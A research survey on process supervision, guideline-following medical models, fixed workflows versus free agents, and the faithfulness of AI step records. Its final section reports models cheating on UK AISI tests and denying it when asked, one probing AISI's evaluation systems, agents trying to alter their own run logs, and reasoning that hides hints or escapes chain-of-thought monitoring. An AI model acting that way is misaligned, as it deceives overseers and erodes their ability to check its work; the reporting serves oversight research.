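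Developers can label reasoning steps without human help by having a model continue from each step several times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. This method undervalues good steps that come before a mistake. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with eye symptoms caused by Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder. A model's first two steps correctly connected the symptoms to the thyroid, but its fifth step gave the wrong cause for the double vision, and the final answer was wrong. The method gave low scores to the two good steps as well.

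For Med-PRM, a large language model instead labelled each step after reading the question, the right answer and retrieved medical documents, including guidelines. Yun and colleagues compared the labels with experts' judgements of 180 steps. On hard questions, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.31 and 0.34 for two versions of the usual labelling method. The 180 steps came from only six questions, so this is a small test.

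Yun and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on these labels, using about 11,700 exam questions. The reward model gives each solution the score of its weakest step. They then trained another model of the same size to imitate high-scoring solutions. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| How the system chose its answer | Before imitation | After imitation |
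|---|---|---|
| One attempt (average of 64) | 68.8% | 67.2% |
| Most common answer in 64 attempts | 74.9% | 75.0% |
| Answer with the highest total score in 64 attempts | 78.2% | 79.2% |

Most of the improvement from 68.8% to 79.2% came from making 64 attempts and choosing among them. Imitation slightly lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. The experiment did not include a version trained on answers alone, and it did not measure adherence to guidelines. It therefore shows that step scores help to select answers, but not that training on them makes a model follow guidelines.

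*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses scores for individual steps as a reward when training models that can search medical documents before answering. Clinicians helped write criteria for five stages of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. The researchers reduced 26 draft criteria to 15 yes-or-no checks by merging those that gave similar results and removing those that nearly every solution passed or failed. A judge model applies only the checks that fit each step, scoring a search on acquiring evidence, for example, and the final answer on assessing the decision.

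They trained two small models on questions from four medical benchmarks and tested them on those four and three others. These are the average accuracies.

| Reward | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Answer, plus one criteria score for the whole run | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Answer, plus a criteria score for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The same kind of criteria hardly helped when training gave the whole run a single score. With a single score, a good early search can lose credit because of a poor final assessment that it didn't cause. When the models began by imitating solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the advantage of step scores over an answer-only reward fell to 1.1 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. The models could apparently learn part of what the step rewards taught from good examples.

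Training also raised the models' average criteria scores by about 15 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report these scores for the models trained on answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the step rewards. The models were also trained on these criteria, which makes high scores easier to get.

When a procedure has exact rules, code can score a model's work. Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained models to assess risk of bias, using rule-based checks of each intermediate step. The models' F1 score was 6.5% higher than with rewards for verifiable outcomes alone, and their final ratings agreed much better with the answers that led to them. The rise in F1 is the more useful result, because code that applies the rules to the answers guarantees that agreement without any training.

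### Generating cases from decision trees

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao et al., 2026) turned 841 American guideline documents into 2,793 small programs, each of which takes facts about a patient and returns the recommended action. GPT-5.4 extracted the recommendations, wrote decision trees for them and checked the trees. A converter then turned each tree into code.

Running the programs on invented patients produced 4,963 ordinary questions with known answers. Another 5,028 questions leave out one fact, change another and ask how the recommendation changes. The models first learned to imitate written explanations of the programs' decisions on both kinds of question. They then went through reinforcement learning on the ordinary questions, with a reward for the right final action but none for the steps.

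This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on four outside medical benchmarks from 53.3% to 58.9%. The trained 4-billion-parameter version reached 55.2%, more than the untrained 9-billion-parameter model. Training on the raw text of the guidelines lowered the larger model's average to 48.5%, so exposure to the documents doesn't explain the gain.

In a control experiment, GPT-5.4 answered the same patient questions by reading the guideline instead of running the program. Training on those answers improved accuracy by 6.5 points on MedCaseReasoning, a set of diagnostic cases, and by 5.6 points on MedQA. Training on the programs' answers improved accuracy by 8.7 and 6.9 points respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on guideline cases, and a smaller part from executing the rules.

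Shen and colleagues also tested whether the models gave sound reasons for their actions. They supplied passages from guidelines that the models hadn't trained on, and two judge models checked whether each response identified the decisive facts and applied the right rule. The last column gives the share of right actions that were supported by sound written reasoning.

| Model | Right action | Right action and sound path, by judge | Sound path, as a share of right actions |
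|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.7% | 51.8%, 50.2% | 88%, 86% |
| Trained on answers read from the text | 64.3% | 55.3%, 55.7% | 86%, 87% |
| Trained on the programs' answers | 68.3% | 58.9%, 60.1% | 86%, 88% |

The trained models wrote more sound paths, but only because they chose the right action more often. About one in eight right actions lacked a sound path before training, and almost the same proportion did afterwards, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the action. One of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, had also written the cases and the reference actions, though a medical expert agreed with 47 of 50 of its verdicts on the paths.

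Generated answers can also contain translation errors. One program for collecting urine samples from children could recommend both a clean-catch sample and a catheter, although the guideline calls for a catheter when a reliable clean catch isn't possible. Shen and colleagues found this error in a targeted check and don't estimate how many other programs have similar faults. Training on a faulty program rewards the model for repeating the program's mistake.

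### How GUIDER rewards several paths

Rewarding steps and answers together is harder when the guideline allows several valid paths, or when a valid path doesn't determine the answer. Bhatt and Zitnik designed GUIDER for both situations. During training, one model plays two roles, "controller" and "policy". The controller imitates reference paths from the guidelines and proposes several candidate paths for each patient. The policy writes its own path and an answer without access to the candidates. Only the policy is needed after training.

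The reward depends on three numbers for each candidate path m. The coverage score s_m is the share of the reference path's steps that the candidate matches, multiplied by a scaling factor. The weight w_m favours candidates with high coverage:

w_m = exp(s_m / 0.2) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.2)

The similarity J_m compares the candidate's words with the words in the policy's path. It is the number of words in both divided by the number in either, after removing common words and any word of one or two letters. The process reward and the total reward are then

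R_process = Σ w_m s_m J_m

R = A × (1 + 0.2 × R_process),

where A is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the *answer gate*: steps earn credit only when the answer is right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes an earlier method for programming, Posterior GRPO, that similarly rewards reasoning only if the finished program is correct.

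In a simplified version of the earlier lung-cancer case, the reference path is "relapse after chemotherapy; poor performance status", and the policy outputs exactly that. Without "after", its path has five words. Bhatt and Zitnik don't give the value of the scaling factor, so this example uses 1.

| Candidate path | Coverage s | Weight w | Similarity J | w × s × J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse after treatment; poor performance status | 1.0 | 0.854 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.569 |
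| Relapse after chemotherapy; consider clinical trial | 0.5 | 0.070 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Liver metastases; poor performance status | 0.5 | 0.070 | 3/7 = 0.43 | 0.015 |
| New bone metastases; continue treatment | 0 | 0.006 | 0/10 = 0 | 0 |

The process reward is 0.593. If the policy chose the right treatment, its total reward is 1 + 0.2 × 0.593, or about 1.12. If it chose the wrong one, the total is 0, even though its path was perfect.

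If the policy had written "cancer came back despite cisplatin; mostly confined to bed", a clinician would recognize roughly the same two findings, but the process reward would be 0 because none of the words match. If it had written "no relapse after chemotherapy; poor performance status", the process reward would be 0.593 again, because the calculation removes the two-letter word "no". Reversing the order of the steps wouldn't change the reward. Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent statements. Word overlap can also reward a path that contradicts the patient's record, so a high process reward is weak evidence that the model followed the guideline.

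These differences matter more than the small bonus suggests, because GUIDER generates four answers per case and adjusts each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If all four answers are right, with rewards of 1.12, 1, 1 and 1, the first is adjusted to about 1.7 and the others to about −0.6. Training then discourages three right answers, perhaps only because they describe sound paths in different words.

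The candidates also allow less variety than the idea of several valid paths suggests, because each one's weight depends on how well it matches a single reference path. If the reference came from NICE's chest-pain guideline, a candidate that followed the Brazilian sequence would score well only where the two shared steps.

### Accuracy and adherence

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B on about 10,500 cases, mainly from MedGUIDE's decision trees for cancer, and compared several training methods. The table gives MedGUIDE's weighted accuracy and an adherence score. GPT-5.4 scored adherence by comparing the clinical meaning and order of the model's written path with the reference path. This is stricter than the word overlap used in training.

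| Training | Weighted accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitate answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitate answers, then reward answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitate one path and the answer | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Imitate one path and the answer, then reward both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding a reference path to the imitation examples raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. Training with rewards recovered only some of the lost accuracy. GUIDER avoided the loss, improving accuracy by 2.4 points and adherence by 19.0 over training on answers alone.

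Bhatt and Zitnik emphasize gains of 3.3 and 3.1 points over the strongest clinical reinforcement learning baseline, but each gain is over a different baseline. Among these baselines, MRPO, which penalizes invalid steps, had the best accuracy (79.2), and CRPO, which rewards accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness, had the best adherence (70.4). FaithMed scored 77.8 for accuracy and 66.9 for adherence. All three were less accurate than the model trained on answers alone (80.1). FaithMed's advantage over answer-only training in its own experiments was therefore not reproduced with this larger model and different set of cases.

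With one candidate path, GUIDER's accuracy was 77.1, below the result for answers alone. It rose to 80.3 with two and 82.5 with four, then levelled off. This fits the idea that comparison with one path penalizes good work, but the gain could also come from averaging over several candidates, which would make the reward less noisy.

It is less clear that the process reward caused the gain in adherence. The controller and policy share all their parameters, so the model is still trained on the reference paths in one role while it is trained with rewards in the other. That continued training could also explain the gain, and Bhatt and Zitnik don't report a version that keeps it but drops the process reward.

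The next table compares the four main clinical methods with training on answers alone, where the researchers ran such a comparison.

| Method | What earns credit | Change in accuracy | Change in adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PRM | Solutions whose weakest step scores well | No such baseline | Not measured |
| MedGuideX | The final action | Its own reward is answer-only; +2.2 and +1.3 points over the control | +3.6 or +4.4 points in sound paths over the control |
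| FaithMed | The answer and the criteria for each step | +6.8 and +4.7 points | Not compared |
| GUIDER | The answer, and the path if the answer is right | +2.4 points | +19.0 points |

Shen and colleagues also tried adding a process reward to MedGuideX's answer reward. A judge model scored whether the reasoning agreed with the most relevant guideline recommendation. Average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 56.2%, and accuracy declined on all four benchmarks. The judge scored the reasoning as a whole, as in the version of FaithMed that hardly improved on answer-only training, and the score had no answer gate. Either feature could explain the decline, as could a poor choice of recommendation for the judge. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

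Although imitating paths sometimes reduced accuracy, the first stage of MedGuideX raised it by 2.1 points on MedCaseReasoning and 3.1 on MedQA. In that stage, the model imitated one explained path per question. One likely reason for the gain is that each path ends in the answer, because a program computed both together. The reference paths in MedGUIDE can end before reaching the answer, so a model may learn to write a correct path and still have to guess between the remaining options.

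All the trained models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. GUIDER beat the much stronger GPT-5.6-Sol on MedGUIDE, where GPT-5.6-Sol scored 70.0 for accuracy and 67.2 for adherence. However, GUIDER had trained on other questions from the same benchmark. On RealMedQA, whose questions are based on NICE recommendations, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2.8 out of 5 and GUIDER scored 1.9. Specialized training may therefore be most useful to an organization that handles many cases under one guideline and wants a small model.

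Such an organization would also have to keep the model up to date. GUIDER and MedGuideX can work without the guideline text, which is convenient while the guideline stays the same. When it changes, a programmer can update a rule executor in one place, but the developer of a trained model has to retrain it and then check that it no longer applies the old rule.

### Tasks without known answers

GUIDER's answer gate requires a known answer for every training case, but Ought proposed process supervision largely for questions whose answers nobody knows. Expert judgements could replace the known answers, though some of them would be wrong. If an expert chooses the better of two answers 89% of the time, as in the earlier calculation, the gate would give no credit to about one in nine perfect assessments.

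The gate also discards much of the information that step rewards are supposed to provide. A model that takes three good steps and then makes a mistake that leads to a wrong answer gets the same zero as a model that guessed wrong. Med-PRM's labels would credit the good steps, as in the Graves' disease example. But its labelling model was also given the right answer, and rewarding steps without a gate risks the gaming that Agrawal observed.

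Generated cases don't need outcomes because they use the guideline's recommendation as the right answer. This works when a procedure's rules determine an action, but not when it requires a judgement, such as whether missing data are "likely" to have biased a trial.

Planted errors are another source of step labels. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check laboratory protocols before anyone runs the experiment. They used language models to help introduce errors into reference protocols, such as an unsuitable material or a step with unmet prerequisites. On a test set of 11,701 steps, BioPRM found 70% of the faulty steps, and 85% of its warnings were correct. The best general model in the comparison, Qwen3.8-flash-next, found 51%, and 67% of its warnings were correct.

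Med-PRM's checker, which was trained on medical exam questions, found only 3% of the faulty steps in the laboratory protocols. After Shao and colleagues adapted it to the protocols, it found 38%, but four fifths of its warnings were false. Each new kind of procedure may therefore need its own labelled errors. Planted errors may also be easier to recognize than the mistakes scientists and models make on their own.

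## Fixed procedures compared with agents that choose their own steps

How much a procedure limits a model depends on how well the same model would work without it, and models have become much better at planning their own work. A fixed sequence that helped a model in 2024 might make a newer one perform worse. This is hard to measure because researchers who compare a fixed sequence with an agent that chooses its own steps often change the model at the same time.

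The cost also depends on how strictly the system has to follow the procedure.

| Condition | What chooses the next step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure enforced | Code that a developer wrote in advance | A server that releases an SOP one step at a time |
| Procedure advised | The model, with written instructions available | An agent with the whole SOP in its prompt |
| No procedure | The model | An agent with tools and a description of the task |

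Under enforcement, every step takes place, though the model may do it badly. Under advice, the model can skip steps or ignore the document.

### Software repair

SWE-bench tests whether a system can fix real faults in software. Each task consists of a problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the Python project it concerns. In 2024, many developers tackled these tasks with agents that opened files, ran commands and decided what to do next from the results, sometimes over 30 or 40 turns. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether the agents needed this freedom. Their program enforced three stages:

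1. *Locate.* The model sees the names of the project's files and picks the suspicious ones, while a separate search adds files with text similar to the report. The model then sees an outline of each file, chooses classes and functions to read in full, and narrows these down to the places that need editing.
2. *Repair.* The model writes several candidate fixes as small edits.
3. *Validate.* The model writes several tests meant to reproduce the fault, and the program runs them on the original code to select one. It then ranks the fixes using that test and the project's existing tests, and submits the best.

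Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 faults (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, at a cost of $0.70 each. This was the best result of any open-source system at the time. Xia and colleagues thought that agents that chose their own steps did worse because they misused their tools, chose poor actions from a very large set, and couldn't recognize misleading information, so one wrong step affected everything after it.

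The sequence resembles the way programmers debug, but Xia and colleagues designed it themselves rather than taking it from a professional document. The program could also run the tests to check its work, an advantage that most professional procedures lack. In 4.3% of the benchmark's tasks, the problem report contained the exact fix, and in 10% it left out information needed to find one.

Later systems kept parts of the sequence. *PatchPilot* (2025) still narrowed the search from files to functions to lines, because this was more stable and efficient than asking a model for the lines directly. It also gave the model tools to search for definitions and added a step for reviewing code related to the suspected cause. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of Nvidia reasoning models, used a version with a simpler first stage so that the model could spend more of its reasoning on the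 repair. The developers then trained the model on writing repairs. A fixed sequence can therefore be useful in training, because developers can improve one step separately.

Free agents have meanwhile spread widely. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies now use them for programming tasks that would take a person up to ten hours. The models, their tools and their training all improved as well, so this spread doesn't show that fixed stages became a burden. However, better models should be less prone to the weaknesses that Xia and colleagues described, so the advantage of Agentless should have shrunk. To measure the change, researchers would have to run one current model on the same faults, both with fixed stages and as a free agent.

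### Research reports

Systems for "deep research" search the web, read what they find and write a report. Some have static workflows, in which developers fix the stages in advance. Agent Laboratory, for example, goes through a literature review, experiments and a write-up. *Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes such workflows as clear and easy to build, but each new kind of task needs its own pipeline. Dynamic workflows let the system change its plan as it learns more. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes a further step, training a model by reinforcement learning to develop its own search strategy.

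*Deep Research* (2025), a survey, explains that end-to-end training in this field can cover everything from splitting up the question to writing the report. Parts that keep names like "search" and "reading" may no longer make sense to a person, as with MuZero's networks.

End-to-end training has worked best for search. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes DeepResearcher, a system that was trained on the live web and began to plan, compare sources and reconsider its work. But the paper also says that developers of such systems have concentrated on finding information, and lack a systematic way to train them to reason over many steps, compare many sources or write good reports. One likely reason is that a program can check the short answers to many search questions, but has no correct answer to compare a report with.

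*DeepAnalyze* (2025) compares the two approaches more directly. Its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to carry out whole data-analysis projects and compared it with "workflow-based" agents that used 17 other models. The trained model beat earlier workflow-based agents on data-analysis tasks. The paper concludes that predefined workflows did well on easy tasks when they used strong commercial models, but limited performance on complex tasks.

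The comparison doesn't fully support this conclusion. The trained model had practised this kind of work, and the others were different models without the same training. Many of the workflow-based agents also used ReAct, a loop in which a model reasons, takes an action and reads the result. ReAct fixes the loop but lets the model choose each action, so these agents had no enforced procedure in the sense of the table above. The experiment shows that training for a task can help more than a general-purpose loop, but we still don't know how much capability agents lose when their research stages are prescribed.

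An experiment could compare these approaches using three copies of one model. The first would have to follow set stages, the second would receive the same stages as advice, and the third would train on ratings of its finished reports. Readers would then count errors they can verify, such as citations that don't support the claims attached to them. Even if the third copy clearly made the fewest errors, systematic reviews would still need the stages, because PRISMA requires reviewers to report how they searched for and screened the studies.

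### Diagnosis

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers tested the same models with and without a prescribed structure. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model has the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the system orders a test not mentioned in the published case, the second model invents a plausible result. A third model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of visits and tests.

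Their system, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth argues for cheaper tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After debating, the panel takes one of the three permitted actions. The system therefore fixes how the model deliberates but leaves the medical decisions to the model, whereas a clinical guideline would specify some of those decisions.

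With OpenAI's o3, the panel raised accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, or about ten more cases out of 304, but the gain was not statistically significant. The cost per case fell much more, from $7,850 to $4,735. A version that also tracked a budget got 79.9% right for about $2,400 per case. Across all tested models, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with the largest gains for weaker models.

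One case shows how the structure could help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 in total, and gave the wrong diagnosis. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. It then asked the patient about hand sanitizer and confirmed the diagnosis with a test, at a total cost of $795.

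*Science* published the study in October 2026. News coverage such as *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026) focused on the comparison with doctors, but the results for newer models are more relevant to the loss of capability. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), published on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reported several of those results. The table adds the earlier result for o3.

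| Model, on difficult cases | Alone | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| o3 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | Almost 87% |

The gain from the panel did not shrink steadily as models improved. GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5 without the panel but higher with it, so its gain of about 15 points comes partly from a low starting point. For weak models, the choice of model still mattered more than the panel, since Gemini 2.5 Flash with the panel scored well below GPT-5 without it.

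On ordinary emergency cases, the panel hardly helped. GPT-5.5 got about 85% right with or without it, at similar cost, and GPT-5 also gained little. Microsoft's researchers said gains shrink as models approach the maximum possible score. Another possibility is that a devil's advocate is most useful when the obvious diagnosis is wrong, which is common in cases a journal chooses for their difficulty.

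It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the roles. In the preprint, the model without the panel received only a few lines of instructions, which told it to ask for enough tests and did not mention cost. The panel included a member whose only job was to save money. A single prompt that listed the five duties as advice might have achieved much of the same saving. Nori and colleagues compared an enforced structure only with no procedure. Testing such a prompt as well would show whether the enforcement was necessary.

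The most accurate version using o3, at 85.5%, also had an advantage unrelated to the roles, because it ran several panels in parallel and had another panel choose the final diagnosis. Several independent runs of o3 without any roles might also have beaten a single run.

### Expert instructions as advice

Agent *skills* are a direct test of written advice. A skill is a folder containing instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent can see which skills are available and decides which, if any, to open. People have published about two million skills.

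Li, Liu and colleagues collected 87 tasks in eight fields for SkillsBench. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours, and each has automated tests that check whether the agent succeeded. The contributors had to supply skills that covered a whole class of problems rather than the answer to one. The researchers then ran the tasks with and without the skills, using 18 combinations of a model and a *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools.

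Every combination did better with skills. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, with individual gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. The gain also depended on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about the same share of tasks in two harnesses without skills (43.0% and 42.1%), but with skills it passed 61.2% in one and 53.1% in the other.

These gains are probably larger than an organization should expect from a typical document. The developers rejected tasks on which the conditions produced no measurable difference, which tends to raise the average effect. Some of the most useful skills also contained working scripts or described file formats that the tests would check. These help an agent pass the tests, but they aren't evidence that following a professional procedure improves its judgement. The experiment also didn't test agents given irrelevant text of the same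 length.

Skills lowered the success rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, by at most 7.4 points. When Li, Liu and colleagues examined such failures, they found that the skill had prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, replaced a better method that the agent would have used without it, or directed the agent to software it couldn't debug. These skills described one correct method without specifying when to use it or what to do if it failed.

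Short instructions worked much better than long ones. Compact skills raised success by 19.0 points and standard-length skills by 21.5, while the most comprehensive skills raised it by 0.7. Length may not be the cause, since harder tasks may have longer skills. Still, an organization that gives an agent a complete professional manual should also test a shorter version.

Agents also have to find the right instructions. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this with the SkillsBench tasks. In the easiest setting, the researchers told the agent to load all the expert skills for the task. In the next, the agent decided whether to load them, and in a third it also had irrelevant skills to choose from. Performance dropped substantially across these settings, even though all three included the expert skills. Even in the first setting, the skills were only advice, since an agent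 can load a document and not follow it.

### Human-written and model-written instructions

An organization might not need professional procedures if a model could write its own. In SkillsBench, three of the agents first wrote skills for a task and then tried to solve it using only those skills. The figures in the last column are derived from the changes that Li, Liu and colleagues report.

| Agent | No skills | Human-written skills | Its own skills |
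|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

All three did worse with instructions they had written themselves than with none. Some of the skills they wrote were wrong but confidently worded. The agents also failed to find some of their own skills, and they wrote skills instead of working on the task, so the result partly reflects a clumsy setup. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which *SoK* (2026) describes, the average loss was only 1.3 points. The test was also limited because, as *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, the agents wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. A professional body has to write its procedure before it knows the cases.

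Automatic methods can do much better than a first draft. In *Skill∞* (2026), an optimized set of skills scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote itself. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic method, which started from a generic skill and built up instructions for each task, while the human contributors had to write for a whole class of problems. Still, the result shows that good instructions don't have to be written by people.

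Optimizing a written skill is a form of outcome supervision, but it produces a document that a person can read and correct before anyone uses it. This document is easier to inspect than a model whose parameters have changed. However, the method needs tasks with known results, and it can still produce instructions that score well on the test without doing the task well.

### Whether better models need less structure

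The SkillsBench results do not clearly show that better models need written procedures, or skills, less. Of the 18 combinations, the six with the highest scores without skills gained 13.4 points on average from using them, the middle six gained 19.2 and the lowest six gained 17.2. But the strongest agents also had fewer failures left to fix. As a share of the tasks that each agent would otherwise have failed, the average gains were 25%, 29% and 23%, with no clear decline at the top.

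Comparisons between successive versions of a model are also mixed. In the same harness, the gain fell from 11.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 for Opus 4.8, but rose from 16.8 for MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 for MiniMax M3. Enforcement may follow a different pattern. When Schabert and Peters released SOPs one step at a time, the three larger models had lower raw accuracy than when they were given the whole document, while the smallest did not. But those models differ in size and maker, so the result isn't evidence of how the effect changes from one generation to the next.

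This may be because a procedure supplies information as well as an order of steps. A better model may need less help with the order, but it can't work out a company's refund limit by reasoning. In SkillsBench, skills raised success by 28.8 points in natural science, where many tasks depend on specialized methods, and by only 9.7 in mathematics. Rewriting the SOPs with exact thresholds and tool names also helped DeepSeek far more than delivering them in steps did. The results for GPT-5.5 in MAI-DxO fit this explanation less well, because the panel's roles raised its accuracy on difficult cases by about 15 points even though they contain no medical knowledge.

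If the explanation is mostly right, an organization could give a strong model the whole procedure as advice and enforce only the steps it needs evidence for. It would still have to log those steps separately. SkillsBench counts a skill as used when the agent opens or invokes it, and its tests check only the result, so its success rates may include ungrounded answers.

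## Whether step records are accurate and whether people can check them

A step record helps oversight only if it reflects what the system did and the person reading it finds any errors. Either condition can fail without the other. A reviewer may overlook a mistake in an accurate log, or carefully check and approve a list of good reasons that had nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

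### What software logs and what a model states

When an agent looks up an order, the order system can log the request and its result independently of the model. If the agent then writes that it approved the refund because the seal was intact, the model generated that explanation as it does any other text. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated step reflects what produced the answer. Most records contain both logged and stated steps.

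| Entry | What writes it | What a checker can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's software | The call took place and returned this result | Whether the model used the result |
| Retrieved passage | The search software | The model received this text | Whether a better passage exists |
| Executed code, such as RoB 2's rules | The program | The rating follows from the answers | Whether the answers are right |
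| Quotation | The model | The words are in the source | Whether they support the answer |
| Reason | The model | Whether it is a good reason | Whether it had any effect on the answer |

Schabert and Peters could count ungrounded answers only because the tools logged their own calls. Asking a model what it did is a poor substitute for such logs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization. All five models cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI used an automated monitor to detect the cheating and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. In one test, where a configuration error had made the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set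 off a security alert.

OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. An organization should therefore store these records where the agent can't write to them, just as an auditor keeps control of the correspondence with a client's bank.

Faithfulness matters most for judgements, such as those about why data are missing in the back-pain example, because a checker can't simply confirm them from a source. Developers can test whether a stated reason affects the answer by changing the facts behind it. Suppose a system's answer to whether missing scores could depend on pain is "yes", and its stated reason is that some patients left when the treatment didn't help. A developer could edit the trial report so that all 38 missing patients moved away for unrelated reasons, and run the system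 again. If the answer is still "yes", the stated reason probably didn't produce the original answer.

### Answering subquestions separately

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic used related tests to compare three ways a model can work through a question. They gave a model 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One of the paper's examples is whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With *chain of thought*, the model reasons in writing and then answers. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text. In the third, *factored decomposition*, it answers each subquestion, such as how big a Great Dane is, without seeing the original question. A final call to the model then combines the answers.

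The researchers then cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, or biased the prompt, for example by having the user suggest an answer. In the second and third rows below, a higher number means the final answer depended more on the written reasoning.

| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions answered separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
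| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a biased prompt | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

When the prompt was biased, the second method, which only wrote the reasoning as questions and answers, lost more accuracy than ordinary chain of thought. Answering each question in a separate call helped because a call containing only a question about the size of a dog gives the model no hint about which final answer the user prefers.

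This protection lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the improvement from written reasoning. The model was closely related to Claude 1.3, so the figures are out of date, but the design still suits professional procedures. RoB 2 already supplies the subquestions, and a rule executor can combine the answers. Biasing information in the trial report, such as a famous journal's name, would still reach every call unless the developer removed it.

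Later models that reason at length before answering did not give reliably faithful accounts of their reasoning either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, compared with about 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

### Less visible reasoning in late 2026

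*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In December 2026, AISI published test results that support this warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

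One of those properties is the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models that AISI tested was about 6 minutes. In a separate test on 37 benchmarks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model can do tasks of about 15 to 40 minutes half the time without written reasoning, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because the model was nearly perfect on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers had to assume that it would fail on a set of longer, hypothetical ones.

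The same researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points. The numbers contain no reasoning, but they apparently let the model do more computation, none of which a reader could see.

Minozzi and colleagues' raters took 28 minutes on average for a complete RoB 2 assessment. Reading a trial report is different from solving a mathematics problem, but a current model may well be able to reach a "high risk" rating before it writes anything, and then write 22 answers that lead to that rating. A checker would see an orderly derivation whether the model reached the rating through the answers or before writing them.

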